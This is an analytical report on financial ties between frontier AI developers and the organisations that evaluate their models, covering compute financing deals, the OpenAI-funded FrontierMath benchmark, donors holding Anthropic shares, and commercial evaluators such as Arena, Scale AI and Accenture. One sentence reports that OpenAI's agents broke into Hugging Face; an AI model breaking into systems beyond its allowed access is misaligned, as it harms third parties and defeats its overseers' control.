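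Outside investors and lenders helped Valor pay for the chips. crypto.news' *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors spotlight* cites a Bloomberg report of a plan to raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion in debt. The private credit firm Apollo separately announced $3.5 billion towards a $5.4 billion purchase. The account of the larger plan is third-hand and doesn't name the sources of most of the money. If Nvidia did invest, it sold the chips, owned part of the company that bought them and held shares in the company that rented them. Its SpaceX stake was worth almost $21 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Chases 3-Week Winning Streak*.

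If xAI's business faltered, SpaceX would have to pay. If SpaceX could not, Valor's investors would lose money before its lenders did, and the lenders could try to sell the chips. If the cause were a fault in one developer's models, other companies would still buy its chips. But a collapse in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and lower the value of the chips at the same time, so the lenders would recover less.

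SpaceX also depends on income from renting computing to another developer. One customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once certain fixed periods end in early 2027. SpaceX's lenders therefore have an interest in Anthropic's success, even if none of them has a contract with it.

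SpaceX has since arranged a larger deal with Apollo. An entity that Apollo manages will buy about $40 billion of chips and equipment and lease them to SpaceX for roughly five years, according to Jornal do Comércio's *SpaceX firma acordo de US$ 40 bi com Apollo para financiar equipamentos* (2026). The parties have not yet signed the final contract. They have published the repayment schedule but not the interest rate or the names of the entity's investors, so the Valor leases are still better evidence of who profits.

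| Deal | Who gets paid | Who loses if the developer falters | Where the names stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and OpenAI | AMD in cash, OpenAI in AMD shares | AMD loses sales, OpenAI the shares it has not earned | OpenAI's own investors |
| Hyperion | Bondholders, then Blue Owl's funds and Meta | Meta up to the cap, then the owners, then bondholders | Asset managers' clients and Blue Owl's limited partners |
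| Valor and xAI | Valor, its investors and its lenders | SpaceX, then Valor's investors, then its lenders | Most of the investors and lenders behind Valor |

### How these deals could reach an evaluator

None of the three deals involves an evaluator. One of them could create a conflict only if someone who profits from it also had something an evaluator wants.

| Route | What is on record | What is only possible |
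|---|---|---|
| The developer gives the evaluator computing or model access | OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing; METR has accepted credits and access | That this has changed a finding |
| A cloud supplier owns part of the developer | Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic | That an evaluator depends on either for free or discounted computing |
| One lender finances both sides | Apollo, PIMCO and BlackRock finance developers' computing | That any of them also lends to an evaluator |
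| An insurer holds the developer's debt and commissions an evaluation | Apollo owns a life insurer, Athene | That an insurer does both |

The last route needs an unusual insurer, one with a reason to have an AI model tested. Athene has little reason to, since it mainly sells retirement income. An insurer that covers businesses against AI failures would have a good one, and it might well own a developer's bonds, since insurers invest heavily in debt. It would then be paying for the evaluation while standing to lose money on its policies if the model failed and on its bonds if the developer failed. Both risks would make it want to know about a fault, but it might not want other bond investors to find out.

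A cloud supplier can link an evaluator to a developer more directly. If it owns part of the developer, as Amazon owns part of Anthropic, any free computing it gives the evaluator comes from one of the developer's shareholders.

### Free computing and model access

Gifts directly from developers are the best documented link. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free model access and computing credits. Transluce's published terms with OpenAI are similar. These disclosures would be more useful if they included amounts, because readers cannot tell whether an evaluator got $5,000 or $5 million in credits.

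An evaluator should not have to pay to test a model that the developer wants tested, just as a financial auditor does not pay to enter a client's warehouse. But if the evaluator can spend free credits on its other research, the developer is helping to fund the organisation.

Suppose an evaluator has $10 million of income and uses $3 million of a developer's credits each year for its own research. The credits make up 23% of its total resources (3 / 13), well above the 10% or 15% benchmarks for financial auditors. But the share would be zero if the evaluator counted only cash fees. The evaluator could fix this by publishing the credits' normal price, what it may use them for, and whether the developer can withdraw them before the work is finished.

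Model access is harder to value because often only the developer sells it. An evaluator that loses $3 million of credits can look for a donor to replace them, but no donor can replace early access to an unreleased model.

### Would a supplier or lender want a biased report?

The favouritism at Moody's is only indirect evidence about suppliers and lenders, because the investors it favoured owned part of Moody's, while most suppliers own no part of an evaluator. A chip maker may badly want a developer to get a good safety report but have no way to influence it.

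When a supplier has influence, it has a fairly strong reason to prefer favorable findings. Customers pay for chips around the time they receive them, so if a hidden fault ruins a developer three years later, the supplier loses only future orders. Guarantees and investments like AMD's make the supplier care more about the long term. A supplier that sells to every developer may not mind which one does best, though it would dislike a finding that led governments to restrict them all.

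Lenders are harder to predict. Because the interest they earn is fixed, they gain little from a report that flatters the developer. In the Apollo deal, SpaceX will repay a twentieth of the cost each quarter plus interest on the rest. At an assumed rate of 7%, the interest on $40 billion would total roughly $7 billion over five years. If SpaceX failed early, Apollo's side could lose several times as much.

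This suggests that lenders want faults found, but whether they do depends on when they expect to be repaid. Suppose a lender has a $100 million loan to a developer and would lose $40 million if the developer failed. An evaluator finds a serious fault.

- The loan has five years to run. If the evaluator reports the fault, the developer repairs it and has a 10% chance of failing anyway, an expected loss of $4 million. If the fault stays hidden, it has a 50% chance of ruining the developer, an expected loss of $20 million. The lender is $16 million better off with an honest report.
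- The loan is due next month, and the developer needs a new loan to repay it. If the evaluator reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that nobody will lend and the developer fails, an expected loss of $20 million. If the evaluator waits a month, the lender gets its money back and the next lender has the problem.

So the same lender could want thorough testing in 2027 and a delay in 2031. Before making a loan, the lender might even pay for an evaluation and want it to be harsh, as long as no one else read it. An evaluator that shares a lender with a developer should therefore disclose the size of the developer's loan and, if it knows, when the loan falls due.

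Some lenders will hardly care about the evaluation. Musk has said that debt markets are now largely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* (2026). He was explaining why SpaceX could borrow when its competitors could not, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But if he is even partly right, much of the money is going to borrowers like Meta and SpaceX, which might be able to repay it from advertising or satellites even after a bad safety report. Lenders to a smaller developer that earns money only from its models would have more reason to worry about what an evaluator finds.

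## Nonprofit evaluators: FrontierMath and donors with developer shares

A nonprofit evaluator such as METR has a board of directors but no owners entitled to its profits. To find its financial ties, investigators have to trace donations to it and its contracts, then check what the donors own.

### OpenAI's purchase of FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a test made up of new and very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. Models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score slightly above 25% (Fortune, 2025).

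The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say who owned the problems. Their ownership became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI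 presented o3.

The contract explains why Epoch did not disclose the sponsorship publicly, but Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them, without naming the company, and did not tell others. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email the problems, so they had reason to assume that nobody outside Epoch would see the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

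### Did OpenAI's access inflate the score?

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If OpenAI had the answers, it could score every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that helped, while a competitor would have to wait for Epoch to run the test.

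Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu had written as if this held-out set already existed, but Epoch was still building it, so for the first weeks the public had only OpenAI's own report of the score.

Later results are more reassuring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers 48 especially difficult problems. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of them, and Epoch held out the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of those were in the held-out set:

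Held out: 5 / 20 = 25%

Available to OpenAI: 3 / 28 = 11%

If access had raised the score, the second figure should be higher. Eight problems are too few to settle this, and they were used to test a later model than o3, but the results show no sign of cheating. The secrecy still did damage, because some mathematicians might have refused the work if they had known about the tie, and readers in December 2024 could not take it into account.

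One commenter suggested regularly asking evaluators whether they have an undisclosed funder, with "yes", "no" and "can't reply" as the possible answers. This would have worked quite well in November 2024, because Epoch could not truthfully have said no. A contract could also forbid answering the question, but an evaluator that stopped answering would attract attention.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding before they start, and to publish its sponsorship and data agreements. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now states that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it. According to the same page, Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors affected every company's scores, and a search for financial ties would not have found them.

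Epoch has also started a collection of unsolved problems, with programs that check proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, any organisation can use these programs for a fee, and Epoch commits not to give anyone exclusive access. OpenAI is still a customer, but its competitors can now buy the same access.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its contracts with developers but not the amounts. OpenAI paid for two more projects in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath data. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients since 2024. The only public figure for the original FrontierMath deal is a LessWrong commenter's cost estimate of $400,000 to $2 million.

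Epoch is more open about donations. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has given it almost $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other listed donations with amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient gave roughly 96% of the money Epoch itemizes.

The page also discloses that Epoch invests part of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks, because it expects them to do best in the scenarios where its work matters most. A search for Epoch's owners would miss this tie because Epoch is the one investing in the companies it scores. The portfolio is diversified, so the effect on any single test is probably tiny. Even so, AEF-1 would require a staff member who held such shares directly to step aside, and Epoch could easily publish the names of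 the stocks or sell its shares in the developers it tests.

### Who pays for the evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) covers 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. It matches each evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that did it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, meaning the developer tested its own model. About 166 were external, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators they use.

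The study also finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies the money, and that this concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. Chance alone always produces some concentration. If ten funders gave out 20 grants at random, each would average two, but the most active would usually give four or five. A funder that gave ten of the 20 would be very hard to explain by chance.

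Rich funders naturally make more grants than poor ones, so funding should be more concentrated than chance would produce. The result therefore rules out luck but doesn't show that the concentration does any harm. The study also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so before December 2024 the same method would have missed OpenAI's part in FrontierMath.

The field is small enough that losing one major donor could shrink several evaluators at once. Brundage and colleagues count only a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular.

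### Coefficient Giving and its founders' Anthropic stake

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, co-founded Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient also advises other donors.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, how large the stake was, or who now decides what happens to the shares.

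The transfer ended the couple's economic interest in those shares, which is an improvement. But the nonprofit now has that interest, and the couple may still have some control over the nonprofit. If the nonprofit funds AI safety work, either directly or through Coefficient, the money available to evaluators rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

A fall in the developer's share price would have little direct effect on the evaluator's funding. Suppose developer shares make up 30% of a foundation's assets, and it gives an evaluator $5 million a year, half of the evaluator's budget. If a damaging report cut the value of the shares by 20%, the foundation would lose 6% of its assets. If it then reduced all its grants by 6%, the evaluator would lose $300,000, or 3% of its budget. If the foundation instead ended the grant over the report, the evaluator would lose the full $5 million. The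 power to refuse a renewal therefore puts much more pressure on the evaluator than the share price does, and a funder has that power whether or not it owns any shares.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* names Coefficient as the source of that grant. The grant and the early investment in Anthropic by Coefficient's founders are on record. The inference that this investment gave anyone at Redwood a reason to be hard on OpenAI is weak, because it assumes that Redwood's researchers knew about the stake and thought Coefficient cared about it.

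Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires people who investigate grants to keep a list of relatives, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might affect their decisions. Coefficient's lawyers can then ask for an independent reviewer or make the investigator step aside. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary of the policy covers what employees own but does not mention what the donors own.

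### What American tax filings show

American charities publish yearly tax returns, which people tracing financial ties usually check first. How much the returns disclose depends on the kind of charity.

| Filer | Are its large donors public? | Are its grants public? | Are its shareholdings public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, such as most nonprofit evaluators | No. The tax authority gets the names, but the public copy omits them. | Yes, for larger grants to American organisations | Mostly as totals |
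| Private foundation, usually with one family's or company's money | Yes | Yes | Yes, company by company |
| Sponsor of donor-advised funds | No | Yes, but not which donor's account each came from | Mostly as totals |

So a tracer learns little about an evaluator's donors from the evaluator's own return and should search the returns of possible funders instead. If the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is a private foundation, its return should list Anthropic among its investments. If it is a public charity, the return may include the stake in a total without naming it. Returns are also filed late. A charity whose financial year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so a gift made this month might not appear until late 2027.

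The revenue figures in Redwood's returns are easy to misread. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Redwood had $10 million of revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, while still spending $2.9 million a year, and treats this as a sign of fragile funding. That may be right, but the drop could also reflect one grant running normally, because American accounting rules generally make a charity record an unconditional grant in the year a donor promises it, even if the money arrives over several years. The return did not name any donors, but Open Philanthropy's own database listed about $25 million in past grants to Redwood.

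Some nonprofits file no return of their own because they are projects of another charity. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, used to be a project of Rethink Priorities. Apollo told donors that their money went to Rethink Priorities, which passed it on. Rethink Priorities' return would have combined Apollo's income with that of many other projects. Here too the funder's records were more useful, since Open Philanthropy listed a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo by name.

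### How donor-advised funds hide the giver

A **donor-advised fund** is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts in money or shares and gets an immediate tax deduction. The sponsor legally owns the assets, but it normally follows the donor's advice about which charities should receive them, and the law sets no deadline for giving them away.

Suppose an employee of a developer puts $1 million of its shares into such an account, and the sponsor later sends the money to an evaluator. The sponsor's return lists a grant to the evaluator but not the account it came from. The evaluator's confidential donor list names the sponsor. Neither document identifies the employee, and if she asked to stay anonymous, the evaluator may not know who she is.

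Gifts from donor-advised funds don't have to be anonymous, though. Epoch lists the people behind three of the ones it received. The largest was $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. An evaluator can refuse any gift from such a fund unless the sponsor or the donor discloses who advised it.

### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's listing could send far more developer shares into charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels.

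The founders pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients, and they may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell most of their shares.

The employees are likely to give sooner. About half take part in a scheme in which Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged $23 billion of stock, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company. Most of them can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

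Because of this matching, an evaluator that refuses developers' money could receive it unknowingly. If Anthropic matched the employee's $1 million with $3 million, and both amounts went into the same account, three quarters of any grant from that account would have come from Anthropic, but the evaluator would see only the sponsor's name.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million of its own shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a grant from it to an evaluator would be a payment from the developer. It also doesn't have to publish a charity's tax return, though Anthropic has promised more details of how it will run the fund.

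In the first days after the listing, no gifts to evaluators were reported. Canelakes reports that Anthropic committed $50 million in November to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area nonprofits, and that the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. KSL adds that at least one founder planned to give to a federal savings scheme for children. The prediction that this wealth will reach evaluators rests mostly on what people close to the money expect. One of them is Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's safety policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company.

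### The evaluators' policies

METR, Epoch and Apollo have each settled on a different way to pay for their work.

| | METR | Epoch AI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Company with a public mission, since January 2026 |
| Fees from developers | Refuses them | Accepts them | Asks for the market rate |
| Named funders | Many, without amounts | Donors of $70,000 or more, mostly with amounts | First investors, without their stakes |
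| Main remaining exposure | Donors who own developer shares; free computing | Repeat contracts; one dominant donor; its own AI stocks | Repeat contracts; investors |

METR has the strictest rule, barring any donation made by an employee of a leading AI developer or at an employee's direction (*Why donate?*). The rule has tightened over time. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described limits that excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of METR's funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with on major risk decisions, though it was usually stricter in practice.

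The current rule depends on where a donor works, so it doesn't cover someone who owns developer shares but works elsewhere. METR thanks "individuals from Jane Street" for their support, and Jane Street, a trading firm, bought Anthropic shares from FTX's estate. Both facts are on record. It would be a guess to say that the firm still has the shares or that those individuals share in its gains, although people at trading firms often receive part of the profits.

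Tallinn is a clearer example. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a copy of the fund's records, lists Tallinn as the source of a $548,000 grant in 2025. None of these records shows how much of Anthropic he still owns.

Pooled funds are harder to check. METR takes money from Longview Philanthropy's funds, and Transformer expects Longview to receive donations from Anthropic's staff. If an employee gave to Longview and Longview decided to support METR, the employee would not have directed the gift, and METR might never learn of the employee's donation. Smaller donations can arrive through the website every.org, which sends them on in batches. METR could partly address this by asking each pooled fund what share of its money comes from developers' staff.

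Apollo Research takes almost the opposite view of fees, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay. It generally asks its clients for the market rate, but refuses pay that depends on the result and other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer step aside from work on that developer.

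One advantage of fees is that they are easier to measure than most donations. A fee has a known payer and amount, so a reader could compare it with the evaluator's income if the evaluator published both. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for developers. But an evaluator that depends on fees, unlike METR, can't annoy a developer without losing income.

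Apollo also has owners now. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and named its first investors, led by the venture firm 50Y. At least one of its three board seats belongs to a director independent of the company and its funders. Apollo's published rule bars investment from the developers it evaluates, but not from a venture firm that also owns part of such a developer, so it is worth repeating the ownership search.

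### The criticism of shared circles

Many people at Anthropic, Coefficient and the evaluators belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to identify the charitable causes that do the most good, or started their careers in it. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic.

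Critics worry more about which organisations get funded than about bribery. If one like-minded group decides who receives grants, evaluators that share its outlook will grow and harsher ones may never hire anyone. As with the rating agencies, the field could then be biased even if every evaluator was sincere. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is not strong evidence, since funders turn down most applicants and she has a stake, but a funder's motives are hard to prove either way.

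*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the same case at length but reports finding no evidence that Karnofsky influenced Coefficient's grants. Its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence is too strong, because Coefficient's staff have to declare close relationships and can be taken off a grant. It also uses the figure of $336 million inconsistently, first for Coefficient's spending on AI safety and later for its spending on all causes, which KSL puts at more than $8 billion.

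Its best example is SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores developers' safety practices, but the evidence is mixed. SaferAI gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. It ranks Anthropic first, but has also lowered the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. That change and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report make crude favouritism unlikely. They don't rule out a shared blind spot, because people who think alike tend to overlook the same things.

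Coefficient accepts part of the criticism. It has said publicly that it provides too large a share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. However, Semafor also expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. If so, the additional money won't necessarily bring in more people to decide where it goes.

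*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a way for evaluators to depend less on donors. Each large developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators, who would have to rotate between developers. A developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. Developers as a group might still prefer a lenient fund, and unless a law required them to contribute, they could threaten to stop paying. The people who run the fund would also need to disclose any shares they hold in developers, since they would have the same power over renewals that Coefficient has now.

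## Commercial evaluators that share investors or contracts with developers

METR can turn down a donation from a developer's employee, but a start-up has much less say over what else its shareholders own. Several venture firms back both AI evaluators and AI developers. Commercial evaluators usually sell to developers too. The names of an evaluator's main investors are fairly easy to find, the sizes of their stakes less so, and the sums in contracts are mostly secret.

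### Irregular and Arena

Irregular tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its work in their system cards. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of funding led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. TechCrunch reported a valuation of $450 million. If the investors had put in all the money at that valuation, they would together own about 18% (80 / 450). Some of it came from an earlier round, probably at a lower valuation, so their actual share is likely higher.

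Sequoia also invested in OpenAI and took part in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. The size of its Anthropic stake is not public, but even 0.1% was worth $1.75 billion after the first day of trading. By comparison, a 10% stake in Irregular would be worth $45 million at its 2025 valuation. Sequoia has little reason to favor one developer over the other, but its stakes in both would lose value if an evaluator's finding led to strict limits on advanced models. Ownership cannot be traced beyond Sequoia's funds, which keep their investors' names private.

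Arena runs a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It began as a research project at Berkeley. In May 2025 it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, and in January 2026 it raised another $150 million at $1.7 billion. Assuming both valuations include the new money, the first group's share shrank slightly when the second group bought in:

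100/600 × (1 − 150/1,700) + 150/1,700 = 15.2% + 8.8% = 24%

The investors in the two rounds together own roughly 24% of Arena, so a register with a 25% threshold would not have to list any of them for their shares. Andreessen Horowitz, one of Arena's investors, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Lightspeed, another Arena investor, has also invested in Anthropic. The university is easier to trace because it is a public body that must answer records requests.

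Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. By December 2025, a few months after they began, these sales were running at about $30 million a year.

The best-known complaint about Arena predates its investors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena had let some large developers test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. With 27 versions and a random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Arena disputed parts of the analysis and said that its testing policy was open to every developer. Several of the researchers also had a conflict of interest, because they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. But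 if they were right about the practice, a leaderboard can favour large developers even if it shares no investors with them, because it needs them to keep submitting models.

### Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale mainly supplies training data, but it also publishes rankings of AI models, including Meta's, based partly on questions it keeps private. Four months before Meta's investment, the US government's AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale as its first outside evaluator.

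This is one of the few cases where ownership can be traced to a person. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, according to Meta's filings, so his share of Scale's profits through Meta's 49% stake is about 6% (0.49 × 0.13). He also has most of Meta's votes, but they give him none at Scale because Meta's shares in Scale are non-voting.

Meta has a more direct route to influence through Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, who left to run Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board. Someone who checked only the votes attached to shares would miss this and conclude that Meta had no power at Scale.

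Scale answered that it remained independent and would not give Meta other customers' confidential data. But Reuters reported at the time that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, was preparing to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. Both companies were presumably more worried about leaks than about biased rankings, but their reaction suggests that experienced buyers see a non-voting stake as a risk.

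Under Illinois's ban, Meta could not hire Scale for its compliance audit, because Meta has a financial interest in Scale. OpenAI could hire Scale, even though Meta would welcome a harsh report on a competitor. Amazon bought shares in Scale in 2024, so if it still has them, Scale and Anthropic share an owner.

### A-LIGN and Schellman

A-LIGN and Schellman are assurance firms, which check companies' security and privacy controls against published standards. Both have private-equity owners. The London firm Hg agreed in 2025 to buy a majority stake in A-LIGN, which Warburg Pincus had previously backed. The New York firm Lightyear Capital invested in Schellman earlier in the decade.

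Private equity firms use an **alternative practice structure** to get around the rule that accountants must own most of an audit firm. The accountants keep a licensed firm that signs the reports, while the investors buy into a sister company that can employ the staff, sell other services and charge the licensed firm for support. A-LIGN and Schellman each pair a licensed firm with a sister company. A tracer who looked up only the licensed firm would find its accountant owners and might miss the investors in the sister company.

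Both private-equity owners have a financial reason to keep developers as clients, even if they own no developer shares. Private-equity funds usually plan to sell a company after several years, at a price based on its yearly profit. If buyers pay 15 times profit, a client that brings in $1 million of profit a year adds $15 million to the sale price, and losing that client shortly before a sale lowers the price by the same amount. Schellman's clients include at least one large developer, Anthropic, which announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its management of AI risks under an international standard, ISO 42001. The fee and the names of most of the private-equity funds' investors aren't public.

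Executives at Schellman and A-LIGN want stricter rules. The White House Accord has no standard for independence, so Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start work. She also warns against firms that test controls they helped design. The note about her under the headline discloses that Schellman sells the services she discusses, but not who owns Schellman. Her proposal has the same gap, since an auditor could list every commercial relationship and leave out its owners. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would probably gain business from such rules, which justifies reading the details closely but not rejecting the idea.

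### Accenture

Accenture's contracts matter much more than its ownership. It is a listed company whose largest shareholders include index fund managers, which own small stakes in almost every large company.

Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group on 9 December 2025. The group sells Claude to large companies, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained to use Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Stanciuc reports that by September 2026 Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

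That month the two companies announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. Neither has disclosed how much of Anthropic's money will go to Accenture as fees. If all of it does, Accenture would receive around $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion revenue. That is far below the 10% or 15% benchmarks for financial auditors.

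The percentage would be very different for Faculty, the AI business that will lead the work. If Faculty had $100 million of other income, the same $200 million would be two thirds of its total. Faculty employs the people who write the reports, so its percentage is the more useful measure of dependence on Anthropic.

The benchmarks also leave out the joint business. Suppose each of the 30,000 trained staff brings in $150,000 a year for Accenture, and a tenth of that work depends on Claude. That would be $450 million a year, more than twice the largest plausible evaluation fee. Accenture could lose this income if companies avoided Claude because of a report. It could reduce the loss by moving some of the work to OpenAI's models, but the staff would need new training.

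More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the open letter against such business ties on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture cited its experience deploying AI as a qualification and did not mention the joint business group in its own announcement. Anthropic defended the direct payment by citing urgency. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can appoint other evaluators.

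In October, Anthropic published its criteria for independence, which rule out shareholdings and financial or operational dependence (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Whether Accenture meets them depends on what counts as dependence, because it could survive without Anthropic but would lose a business it has spent a year building.

Accenture also seems to have less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic. METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions, but Reuters reports that Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited publication rights for now. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before. Accenture, the evaluator with the most to lose commercially, may therefore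 also need Anthropic's approval to publish unfavorable findings.

In the same negotiations, the companies discussed protecting trade secrets by barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. This is sensible for individual employees, but applying it to a small firm would leave the firm with a single client, which could make its dependence worse.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

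An owner can also remove a tie by giving up the shares. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest AI models. In July 2024, while legislators were debating the bill, Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, began selling AI safety testing. Critics, led by the news site Pirate Wires, accused him of promoting a law that would bring customers to his company. Within days, Hendrycks announced he would divest his stake and continue to advise Gray Swan without pay. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

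Hendrycks announced his divestment without naming a buyer or a price, so outsiders could not check whether he had kept some right to future gains. Divesting still answered the criticism, because his critics had objected to his financial stake and he gave it up. He gave up relatively little, since Gray Swan had only just launched. Sequoia would give up far more by selling its developer shares, as would Meta by selling its 49% of Scale.

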